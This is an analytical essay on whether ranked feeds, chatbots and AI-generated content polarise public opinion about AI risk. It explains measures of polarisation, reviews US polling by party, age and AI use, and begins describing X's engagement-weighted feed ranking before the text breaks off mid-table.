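# Do AI-Driven Feeds, Chatbots and AI-Generated Content Polarise Public Views on AI Risk?

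## What the question asks and what polarisation means

AI risk means the harms that people expect from artificial intelligence (AI), such as job loss, machine-made misinformation, humans losing control of AI systems and, at the extreme, human extinction. People increasingly hear about these harms through AI itself. A recommender system predicts how a user will react to each post or video and orders that person's feed accordingly. A chatbot answers questions in conversation using generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video on request. The same kind of model writes the summaries above many search results. Ranked feeds, chatbots, AI summaries and AI-generated content make up an AI-mediated information environment, which might move opinions on AI risk further apart, shift them as a whole, or bring them closer together.

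The answer depends partly on what "polarise" means. People use the word for public alarm, for differences between two parties in polls, and for hostility between the two sides. These are separate conditions, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

### How people get their news

The fullest recent figures come from a yearly survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford. Its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), which draws on about 97,500 respondents in 48 markets, reports that 54% of people use social media or video networks for news each week, compared with 52% for television and 51% for news organisations' own websites and apps. These platforms lead for the first time, although the institute cautions against making much of the two-point gap with television. They moved ahead because use of television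 and news sites fell while platform use stayed roughly level. In 2021, according to Tobitt's *Publishing trends for 2026* (2026), the figures were 56% for platforms, 64% for television and 63% for news sites.

Chatbots are a much smaller channel. Ten per cent of respondents use one for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, but Tobitt reports that the figure stayed at 6% in the United States and 4% in the United Kingdom. Only 1% of people call AI their main source of news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). All these figures cover standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google Gemini and exclude AI summaries in search results. Google mostly switches those summaries off for breaking news, but they may still appear for questions such as "will AI take my job?", so the survey probably understates how many people read machine-written answers about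 AI.

People who use chatbots for news are also an unusual group. Use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. It is higher at both ends of the political spectrum, at 16% among the very left-wing and 15% among the very right-wing, which the Reuters Institute attributes to their greater interest in news. The most common use is asking a follow-up question (42% of users). A third of users ask the chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is, so they rely on it for some of their judgement as well as for finding news.

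These figures cover news in general, so they do not show how people hear about AI risk. The 54% is also not the share of the public whose views on AI have shifted because of a ranking system. People on these platforms are often reading or watching established news organisations.

### The argument under test

The case for thinking that AI systems divide the public on AI risk has four premises.

1. AI systems show different people different material about AI risk.
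2. People's own choices widen that difference, because they pick sources and items that fit what they already believe (selective exposure).
3. People read the same evidence differently, because they judge it partly by whether its conclusion is welcome (motivated reasoning).
4. Together these move opinions apart, and do not merely move them up or down.

The first three premises can all be true while the fourth is false. Suppose a feed shows a translator stories about AI taking translation work, and shows her brother, a security engineer, stories about AI systems slipping out of their operators' control. Their news barely overlaps, but both end up more worried about AI, and the gap between their views may not change. Or suppose a chatbot tends to reassure people who are alarmed and to list dangers for people who are complacent. It then gives people different material but brings their views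 closer together. So showing that two people's feeds differ doesn't establish that their opinions diverge.

Only the first premise is about the technology itself. Selective exposure and motivated reasoning can also shape how people read a newspaper or argue in person, so they count against feeds and chatbots only if those systems make the habits easier to indulge or harder to correct. The survey looks mildly reassuring on selective exposure. 20% of respondents say they prefer news that shares their point of view, and more than twice as many say they prefer impartial news. In the United States and Britain, people on both the left and the right lean somewhat further towards like-minded sources. But the survey records what people say they prefer, not what they click on. The Reuters Institute also finds that most people on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok say they generally see news only while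 they are there for other reasons, which leaves more of the choice of news to the software.

### Spread, camps and shifts

According to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), almost every definition treats polarisation as an accentuation of differences. The definitions have little else in common. *Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes nine senses of the word and notes that the list is not exhaustive.

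*Have Americans' Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?* (DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson, 1996), the classic treatment, tested whether two decades of surveys supported the talk of an American culture war. It separates polarisation as a state, meaning how opposed opinions are relative to some theoretical maximum, from polarisation as a process, meaning that the opposition is growing. The claim that feeds and chatbots polarise is about process, so the public's current level of division can neither establish nor refute it. A deep division might be older than the feeds, and a fairly united public might have been more united still without them.

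The table below uses invented numbers to show the main distinctions. In it, 100 people rate their worry about AI from 1 (none) to 7 (extreme). Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, the usual measure of spread. Kurtosis describes the shape of a distribution. In the version DiMaggio and colleagues use, it falls as opinion flattens out and approaches −2 as people divide into two camps.

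| Invented public | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average | Variance | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| More worried, no more divided | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| Wider spread, no camps | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.0 | −1.3 |
| Two camps, close together | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
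| Two camps, far apart | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.0 | −2.0 |

In the second row the whole public has become more worried. A pollster who counted everyone at 5 or above would report a rise from 10% to 70%, but the distances between people's views have not changed. *Opinion dynamics* treats consensus on any position, including an extreme one, as the minimum of polarisation, so a public that unanimously expected AI to kill everyone would not be polarised at all.

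Two publics can also have nearly the same average view but very different spreads, a difference that comparing averages alone would miss. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) places survey respondents on common scales of political attitudes, none of them about AI. Israel and South Korea have similar averages on social liberalism, at +0.08 and +0.10, but the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.78 in Israel and 0.30 in South Korea.

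Spread and clustering also don't always increase together. The third public in the table is more spread out than the starting one, but people are evenly scattered and form no camps. The fourth has split into two camps with nobody between them, yet its variance has gone down. According to DiMaggio and colleagues, one reason the empty middle matters is that people in middle positions can often broker between the extremes.

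No single statistic captures all this. The distance between the two most extreme respondents, which Bramson and colleagues list as one of their nine senses of polarisation, ignores everybody else. Mouw and Sobel objected that kurtosis does not measure bimodality, meaning whether a distribution has two peaks, and *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024) repeats their objection. The table supports this, since the evenly scattered public scores −1.3 even though it has no camps. It is safer to look at the distribution itself.

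Polarisation has to be measured from people's own views, not from whether they think their country is divided. Fiorina's *Has the American Public Polarized?* finds that Americans believed the public had polarised when its distribution of views had changed little in four decades. It also finds that the most politically involved people were the least accurate about this.

### Parties, feelings and certainty

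So far nobody in the invented public has had a party. The partisan gap is the difference between two parties' supporters in the share, or the average, that holds a view. It can open while the public as a whole stays exactly as it was. Divide the 100 people at the starting point between two parties of 50, and then rearrange them:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A, before | 5 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 3.0 |
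| Party B, before | 5 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Party A, after | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 3.8 |
| Party B, after | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

The two parties' combined totals are 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 both times, so the shares of people at the extremes and in the middle haven't changed. But the partisan gap has grown from zero to 1.6 points, and you can now infer a good deal about a person's worry from their party. This is partisan sorting, which means that views line up more closely with party, whether or not their overall spread changes.

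In *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, the political scientist Morris Fiorina gives an example of the opposite case. He imagines 100 Democrats, of whom 70 are liberal and 30 conservative, 100 Republicans in the reverse proportions, and 100 moderate independents. Half the moderates then become liberal and half conservative, and they join the parties in proportions that keep each party's split at 70 to 30. The electorate has polarised because no moderates remain, but the parties are no better sorted than before.

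Sorting can happen in several ways. A calm supporter of Party A may grow worried, or may stay calm and move to Party B. Over decades, unsorted voters may also die and be replaced by better-sorted young ones, without anyone changing their views or their party. Only the first route involves a change of mind about AI, but any of them could widen the partisan gap from one survey to the next.

Some of the long American debate over polarisation is about what the word means. Abramowitz and Saunders count the alignment of views across issues as polarisation, as *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* notes, whereas Fiorina uses the word for a shift from the middle to the extremes. Baldassarri and Gelman (2011), in *Partisans Without Constraint*, report that Americans' attitudes had become no more variable over two or three decades, while the electorate had become more partisan. That finding may be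 slightly out of date. Using data up to 2018, Desmet and Wacziarg (2021), in *The Cultural Divide*, find that disagreement between individual Americans has risen in recent decades, and that the divide by political orientation has grown. None of this work concerns AI, but it shows that partisan sorting and the spread of opinion can change at different rates within a country.

Alignment across issues matters because AI risk covers several separate questions, and someone may worry about jobs but dismiss talk of extinction. DiMaggio and colleagues imagine a world in which everyone takes an extreme position on every issue but picks the side by tossing a coin. Opinion on each question would be maximally divided, yet no stable camps could form, because people who agreed on one question would often disagree on the next. If views on jobs, misinformation and loss of control became correlated with each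 other and with party, that would be a more serious division than a wide spread on any one of them. Ibrahim and colleagues find that countries' rankings on spread, clustering and alignment are almost unrelated. They also find that the correlation between a person's social and economic views is close to zero in the median country but +0.70 in the United States, the highest they measure. Results from American samples therefore come from an unusually aligned public and may not apply well elsewhere.

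Affective polarisation concerns how people feel about each other rather than their positions on issues. Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019), in *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States*, use the term for animosity between the parties. Ordinary Americans increasingly dislike and distrust the other party's supporters and call them hypocritical, selfish and closed-minded. In the "before" rows above, the two parties hold identical views on AI, but their supporters could still detest each other. A feed full of insults might raise that hostility without changing anyone's opinion about AI risk.

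People can also become more certain of their opinions without changing them. A person may rate her worry at 4 and call it a guess, then rate it at 4 a month later and be sure of it. Neither table would show the change. Greater certainty may well make her harder to persuade in either direction, but opinions are no further apart until somebody's position changes.

### How much of the disagreement party explains

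A partisan gap in percentage points says how far apart two groups are on average. It does not say how much of a country's disagreement runs between the parties and how much runs inside them. Desmet and Wacziarg (2018), in an earlier version of *The Cultural Divide*, answer that with an index from population genetics. They take the chance that two people drawn at random give different answers and compare it with the same chance for two people from the same group, averaged over the groups. The proportional drop is the share of disagreement that group membership explains. For a yes/no question and two parties it reduces to:

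**share explained = a × b × (p1 − p2)² / (p(1 − p))**

Here a and b are the two parties' shares of the sample, which add up to 1 because the calculation covers only their supporters. The parties' rates of agreement are p1 and p2, and the overall rate is p. The bottom of the fraction measures total disagreement, and the top measures how much of it lies between the parties.

Suppose each party makes up half the sample, and 70% of Party A and 50% of Party B agree that AI is a serious threat to jobs. The overall rate is 60%. The top of the fraction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2², or 0.01, and the bottom is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, so the share is about 0.042. Two people drawn at random disagree 48% of the time, and two people from the same party disagree 46% of the time. A 20-point gap, though large enough to make headlines, therefore accounts for about 4% of the disagreement. Because the formula squares the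 gap, doubling it to 40 points (80% against 40%) quadruples the share to about 17%.

Real shares tend to be small. The same two economists report in ProMarket that party explained an average of 1.4% of disagreement across dozens of questions in a long-running American survey of social attitudes between 1972 and 2016, though the figure rose sharply towards the end of the period. They warn that a small share is not necessarily harmless. In their earlier work, countries whose ethnic groups differed more in culture had more civil conflict and fewer public goods, even though those differences explained very little of the total disagreement. The formula also leaves out everyone without a party, and Fiorina estimates that as much as 40% of the American electorate claims no party.

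Yes/no questions can also make a shared change of opinion look like polarisation. With only two possible answers, the amount of disagreement depends entirely on the share of people giving each answer, and it peaks when the public splits evenly. If worry about AI rose from 20% to 50% in both parties, the chance that two random people disagree would rise from 32% to 50%, even though everyone who changed their mind had moved in the same direction. Desmet and Wacziarg describe a similar pattern for marijuana legalisation in the United States, where disagreement rose as opinion moved from general opposition towards majority support, and then began to fall. Researchers cannot distinguish a public that is dividing from one that is halfway through changing its mind by looking at a single percentage, but they can with questions that use a graded scale.

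### What would show that AI systems are the cause

If the partisan gap on an AI risk widened while people spent more time with feeds and chatbots, that would not show that feeds or chatbots caused it. Politicians might have taken sides in the same months, or people might have switched parties. Comparing users with non-users at one moment would not establish the cause either. Chatbot use for news is more common at both political extremes, so a survey would find more extreme politics among chatbot users even if no chatbot had changed anyone's mind.

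Random assignment deals with this. If chance decides who gets the re-ranked feed or the conversation with a chatbot, the two groups start out alike on average, and any later difference larger than chance would produce is the effect of the treatment. Recording party beforehand also rules out party-switching as an explanation. When randomisation is impossible, a credible substitute is an event or rule that changed what people saw for reasons unrelated to their opinions, such as a platform introducing a new ranking in one region before another. The comparison is worth little if the platform picked the region because its politics were heated, since the change was then related to people's opinions.

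The analysis has to test whether views became more divided, not just whether they changed. A chatbot may make people half a point more worried on average without polarising them, if supporters of both parties move by the same amount. The average effect can also be zero because the worried became more worried and the unworried less so, which is polarisation. To distinguish these cases, a researcher must compare the spread of answers among people who used the chatbot with the spread among those who didn't, or check whether people who started with different views moved in different directions.

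Even a good experiment of this kind measures only the effects on the individuals in it. If feeds reward politicians for starting arguments about AI, the control group hears those arguments too, so comparing the groups misses that part of the effect.

Finally, the outcome has to be a view about a specific AI risk, since views on job loss and extinction may not change in the same way. Most of the relevant experiments measured attitudes to other political subjects. They can show that a mechanism works for those subjects, but applying the results to AI risk assumes that it works similarly there. The actual effect on views of AI risk could be larger or smaller. People with few settled views on a newer subject may be easier to move, but they also have less of a party line for a feed to bring to mind.

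## How divided the public is over AI risk

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has the best record of how opinion has changed. Every year since 2021, it has asked US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Pew recruits respondents by randomly sampling home addresses, and it counts independents who lean towards a party as supporters of that party. The table shows the percentage who felt more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center, 2026).

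| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 | Republicans +14 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 | Republicans +14 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 | Republicans +13 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 | Republicans +9 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 | Democrats +1 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 | Democrats +7 |

The last two readings are both from June. The 2025 survey had 5,023 respondents, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025).

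Between 2021 and 2023, concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, so the gap between them hardly changed. Since 2023, the national figure has stayed at about half, but concern has fallen by 10 points among Republicans and risen by 10 among Democrats. The gap closed and then reopened, with Democrats now more concerned than Republicans. It has widened since 2025 but in 2026 was half its 2021 size, so whether the parties appear to be moving apart or closer together depends on the starting year.

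The change since 2023 has been almost entirely partisan sorting. In 2023, 52% of all adults were more concerned than excited, 36% felt both equally and 10% were more excited. In 2026 the figures were 52%, 37% and 9%. Scoring "more concerned" as 1, "equally" as 0 and "more excited" as −1 gives a variance of 0.51 in 2021, 0.45 in 2023 and 0.43 in 2026. A three-point scale is crude, but it shows no sign that public opinion is spreading out. As Republican concern fell, the share of Republicans who felt both equally rose from 31% to 40%, while the share who were more excited rose only from 9% to 10%.

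Most of the change came from liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. Concern among liberal Democrats rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026, while concern among conservative Republicans fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties did not change significantly. Party averages therefore understate the shift among the most ideological supporters, who moved 32 points relative to each other in three years.

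The parties also switched places on jobs, almost entirely because more Democrats came to expect losses. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In 2026, 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats said so.

### Why the size of the gap depends on the question

Other polls from 2026 show much wider partisan gaps. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September and found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a poll for The Economist on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans (YouGov, 2026, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*).

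The formula from the previous section converts these gaps into the share of disagreement that party explains. If the two parties are of equal size, Pew's 2026 figures give 0.25 × 0.07² / (0.525 × 0.475), or about 0.5%. The AP-NORC figures give 0.25 × 0.22² / (0.65 × 0.35), or about 5%, and YouGov's give about 6%. The AP-NORC gap is three times as wide as Pew's, but the share explained is about eleven times as large because the formula squares the gap. The share for general unease about AI is well below Desmet and Wacziarg's average of 1.4% for American social attitudes, while the share for the pace of development is well above it. Even on pace, roughly 95% of the disagreement is within parties.

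Different pollsters and different weeks might account for some of this. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania avoided that problem by asking the same 1,320 adults many questions in a survey from 16 June to 19 July 2026. The percentages in the table come from Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The share explained is calculated here, again for parties of equal size. All rows but the last concern AI's expected impact over the next ten years.

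| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Share explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative for the US overall | 41 | 36 | 5 | 0.3% |
| Negative for privacy and data security | 74 | 65 | 9 | 1.0% |
| Negative for children's safety online | 66 | 57 | 9 | 0.9% |
| Negative for the accuracy of online news | 57 | 45 | 12 | 1.4% |
| Negative for education and skills | 46 | 33 | 13 | 1.8% |
| Negative for jobs | 66 | 50 | 16 | 2.6% |
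| Negative for the environment | 58 | 37 | 21 | 4.4% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80 | 58 | 22 | 5.7% |

The margin of error on a gap between groups of this size is around seven points, so the first row is compatible with no partisan difference. The gaps in the last two rows exceed that margin, and both rows concern subjects on which the American parties disagreed long before AI became an issue: the environment and government regulation. Party seems to matter less on questions that are less connected to an older dispute.

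A broad question also lets each respondent decide which harms to weigh. A Republican thinking of her children's phones and a Democrat thinking of power stations may both answer "negative". They agree on the broad question, but they could disagree about a proposed law on phones or power stations. The small gap in Pew's series is therefore weak evidence that the parties agree about particular risks.

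The answer options also affect the results. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, and 37% of adults did so in 2026. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in April for their overall view of AI, 53% of Republicans were favourable and 61% of Democrats were unfavourable. Majorities of the two parties were therefore on opposite sides, while Pew found the parties seven points apart that year.

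Polls that ask similar questions can get different results. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points, while AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points in September. Republican opinion may have shifted over the summer, or the two pollsters may have reached different kinds of Republican. Two polls are not enough to tell which explanation is right or to establish a trend.

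### Agreement on human control and regulation

About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans held that view, as they did on protecting workers. Republicans put more weight than Democrats on economic growth and competing with countries such as China, and less on limiting environmental harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

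Someone can agree that human control of AI matters, and want the government to protect it, while thinking the danger of losing it is remote. The question also involves no trade-off. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included one, and found 86% of Americans in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Support that high limits how partisan the question can be. Even if all of the other 14% were Republicans, most Republicans would still be in favour, provided they made up more than 28% of the sample.

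Both of Annenberg's 2026 surveys found that majorities in each party think the government has done too little to regulate AI. In February and March, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans held this view, and by the summer 80% and 58% did. The bipartisan majorities are more useful to a legislator counting votes, while the gap of more than 20 points is more useful to someone asking whether party predicts opinion.

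*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) argues that AI regulation is less polarised than other issues. Its survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said that she would. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but it was still close to the gaps of 75 or 76 points for immigration, inflation and the economy. The comparison mostly measures loyalty to a candidate, so it is weak evidence of what people want done about AI.

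Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, make a stronger claim of unity based on an earlier poll. In April 2025, they found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation of AI. They describe the parties as being "of one mind", partly because party had no significant effect after they adjusted for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. But party and ideology overlap so heavily in the United States that adjusting for ideology removes much of the partisan gap. The raw difference of 12 points is a better measure of how far apart Democrats and Republicans were.

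People agree even less about who should make the rules. In a Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 33% and 54%. These answers probably reflect people's views of the two governments more than how dangerous they thought AI was.

### Loss of control and extinction

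People who are uneasy about AI in daily life may be thinking of scam calls or schoolwork, so views about catastrophe need separate questions. The level of worry also varies a good deal with the phrasing. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". YouGov reports that in March 2026 only 41% were concerned that an unspecified technology would cause the end of the human race. In that survey, 46% of Democrats were concerned, compared with 37% of Republicans.

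In the April 2025 Massachusetts poll, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed that AI would threaten the future of humanity.

In a newer poll, the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026 and sorted them into left and right by their vote in the 2024 presidential election. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% on each side thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. A further 26% on the left and 17% on the right saw a significant risk of this, and 29% and 27% a moderate one. The partisan gap therefore varies with the cutoff, from zero for near-certainty to 9 points for a significant risk or worse and 11 points for a moderate risk or worse. YouGov's 24-point gap on "very serious" risks could also change with a different cutoff, because it counts only people who chose the strongest description.

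Common Dreams, a progressive outlet, ran an article titled *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, and the article in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, also had a headline about how many Americans share that fear. In this case, at least, readers on both sides saw much the same message.

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about the possibility "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In a second YouGov (2023) survey of 1,989 adults that November, the figure was 43%. The longest-running comparison of views on extinction is by ideology. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, so the share of liberals who were concerned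 had gone from 3 points below that of conservatives to 17 points above it. The questions were probably the same in both years.

This differs from Pew's pattern. General concern fell among conservative Republicans, but conservatives' fear of extinction and Republicans' expectation of job losses did not change. Only the other side grew more worried about these two risks. Conservatives seem to have become more ambivalent about AI in daily life without revising their view of its worst outcomes.

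Ideological gaps also tend to look wider than partisan ones because they leave out people who call themselves moderate, so the 17-point gap is not directly comparable with the 7-point gap from Massachusetts. The gap by party may well have grown since 2025, and the 11-point gap in the Public First poll is consistent with that, but the three polls each divide people differently.

Hardly any polls report the spread of opinion. One exception is *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a study of persuasion in the United States and Britain. It asked 1,800 Americans to rate four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

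- AI is likely to cause widespread unemployment.
- People risk losing control over their lives as AI takes over decisions.
- Military AI could escalate conflicts unintentionally.
- Unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence.

The average across the four answers was 5.15, with a standard deviation of 1.32. If the sample had split between the two ends of the scale with the same average, the standard deviation would have been about 2.8. Averaging four answers narrows the spread somewhat, but the figures still suggest that the public's views cluster on the worried side of the scale.

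In the same data, people who fear for jobs also tend to fear loss of control and extinction. The four questions had a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how consistently people answer related questions) of 0.82, which implies an average correlation of about 0.5 between any two of them. The link between these worries and political party is still modest.

### Age, gender and use of AI

Americans' views differ more by age than by party on several questions. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI's overall impact to be negative, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The figures were 67% and 35% for the environment, 69% and 50% for jobs, and 63% and 43% for the accuracy of online news. Each gap is larger than the partisan gap on the same item. This comparison slightly overstates the importance of age relative to party, because it leaves out everyone between the youngest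 and oldest groups, whereas nearly all adults lean towards one party or the other. On regulation, the two age groups barely differed (74% and 70%).

*U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, found the same contrast. Among people aged 18 to 25, 57% rated AI as highly risky for society, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. Democrats and Republicans differed by less than two points (48.7% and 47.0%). Eom and colleagues conclude that AI remains a relatively nonpartisan issue. This fits Pew's finding for 2025 but may already understate the partisan gap, because the interviews predate the 2026 surveys in which Democrats became more concerned than Republicans.

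Age differences are less consistent on the pace of AI. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. But in a Fox News poll of registered voters in early 2026, those aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say that the use of AI was moving too fast. Similarly, 28% of adults under 45 in YouGov's May survey were content with the current pace, compared with 18% of older adults. Young people seem to expect more harm from AI without consistently wanting it to slow down.

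Women are somewhat more worried than men. In the Wisconsin survey, 51% of women and 45% of men rated AI as highly risky for society. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of 1,001 registered voters surveyed in December 2025 were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. The rise was 9 points among women and 13 points among both liberals and voters under 30.

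Demographic and political traits predict little about how concerned people are about AI. In an October 2025 study by Clearer Thinking, a research group that publishes studies of psychology and reasoning, a statistical model combining these traits explained only 8% of the variation in concern. Being a woman and being spiritual had small effects, and political alignment had no significant effect. At least at that date, most disagreement about AI was between people with similar traits.

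People who use AI often are more hopeful about it in general. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of adults who had not used AI in the past month expected its impact on the country to be negative, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. But the three groups gave almost the same answers about specific harms. On jobs, 58% of non-users, 59% of light users and 57% of heavy users expected a negative impact. On privacy, the figures were 68%, 69% and 69%. Heavy users seem to see more benefits in AI but expect the same harms.

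The relationship between AI use and concern was reversed in an earlier survey about extinction. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Early users may have been the people who followed AI news most closely. Neither comparison of users with non-users shows how using AI affects opinion, and Annenberg asked about any use of AI, most of which is unrelated to news.

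### Outside the United States

Surveys outside the United States mainly measure how worried people are about AI, rather than how divided they are. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, cites a British survey in which 29% of respondents said they would avoid AI because it might replace their job, and an international survey in which 53% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. Those studies date from 2018 and 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. The review also reports scepticism in Germany about facial recognition and surveillance, and links between fear for jobs and negative attitudes in Spain and Australia. These findings show that people outside the United States are also uneasy about AI, but not whether their unease follows party lines.

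There is some reason to expect opinion on AI risk to follow party lines less closely outside the United States. Ibrahim and colleagues found that Americans' views on different issues are unusually aligned, so views on a new issue are less likely to become tied to views on existing ones in other countries. This is an inference from other subjects and needs testing on AI risk directly. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey across several countries, includes a suitable question, with a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". Pollsters would need to repeat it over several years and break the answers down by party.

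### What these surveys can say about causes

Most of the figures above compare groups at different dates, and people move in and out of those groups. Some of the 18-point rise among Pew's liberal Democrats between 2023 and 2026 could come from worried moderates who began to call themselves liberal, or from unworried liberals who left the party. These shifts seem unlikely to explain most of so large a change, but the published percentages cannot rule that out.

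Annenberg's two 2026 surveys can show whether individuals changed their minds, because 1,241 people answered both. Among these people, opposition to new data centres in their own area rose by 12.5 points in four months, with a margin of error of less than four points either way. In the full samples, opposition rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The clearest shift Annenberg recorded in 2026 therefore occurred in both parties and slightly narrowed the gap between them. Views on regulation and on AI's overall impact did not change significantly over the same months.

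Even interviews with the same people do not show why they turned against data centres. New building plans, electricity bills, campaign advertising or a run of videos in a feed could each have produced the same change in the percentages. Annenberg also asked how much people had heard about AI, and the share who said they had heard at least a moderate amount was 78% in the spring and 76% in the summer. A general increase in how much people thought they were hearing about AI therefore does not explain the shift.

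Several of the widest gaps date from September 2026, when warnings from current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic were in the headlines and national politicians were arguing about whether to slow AI development. Answers given at such times may reflect a brief reaction that would fade in a calmer month.

The trend limits the case against feeds and chatbots. American concern rose most between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, and by almost the same amount in both parties. Recommender systems were already ordering most people's social media by then. Anyone who argues that these systems polarise opinion on AI risk has to explain why they did not do so when concern was growing fastest, and why the later change was concentrated among liberals and conservatives while moderates' views stayed the same.

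## What ranked feeds do to exposure and opinion

Concern about AI rose in both parties in the United States between 2022 and 2023. A ranked feed could produce that pattern, or it could push people's views apart. If alarming posts hold nearly everyone's attention, a system that ranks posts by the attention they get will put them near the top of most feeds. If they attract some people and repel others, the same system will show the two groups different posts. The outcome depends on how the ranking works and how people react to it. Almost all the evidence on people's reactions comes from experiments on party politics, not on AI risk.

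### How a feed ranks posts

The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of the code behind its "For You" feed. According to documentation from X (2026), the software builds a feed in five steps:

1. It collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, and searches the rest of the platform for posts that match the user's past behaviour.
2. It removes duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.
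3. An AI model takes the user's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates how likely the user is to react to each remaining post in various ways, such as liking, replying to or reporting it.
4. The software multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results.
5. It sorts the posts by score and shows the ones at the top.

The core of the calculation is a weighted sum:

**score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)**

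Welcome reactions have positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code that X released in August 2026, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. Each second that the user is predicted to spend on a post adds 0.004. Some weights are large partly because the actions are rare, and a tiny probability needs a large multiplier to affect the score. The weights apply to predictions about one user, not to counts of what other people have done, so one report does not cancel out 468 likes.

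After adding up a post's score, the software adjusts it, for example by lowering it for repeated posts by the same author and for posts from accounts the user does not follow. None of the actions X lists is a judgement of whether a post is accurate. A reply counts the same whether it contains thanks or an insult.

### Two posts and two users

Suppose one post summarises a study of how many clerical jobs AI might replace in ten years, and explains how uncertain the estimate is. Another says that AI will take every office job by next summer and that the companies are hiding it. Ruth often replies to and shares warnings about AI. Omar reads long articles about AI and has reported a few sensational posts. Neither Ruth nor Omar follows either author.

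The predictions below are invented, but the weights are those from August 2026. The table leaves out the model's other predictions and the later adjustments.

| Prediction | Weight | Ruth, measured post | Ruth, alarming post | Omar, measured post | Omar, alarming post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 6% | 8% | 10% | 1% |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
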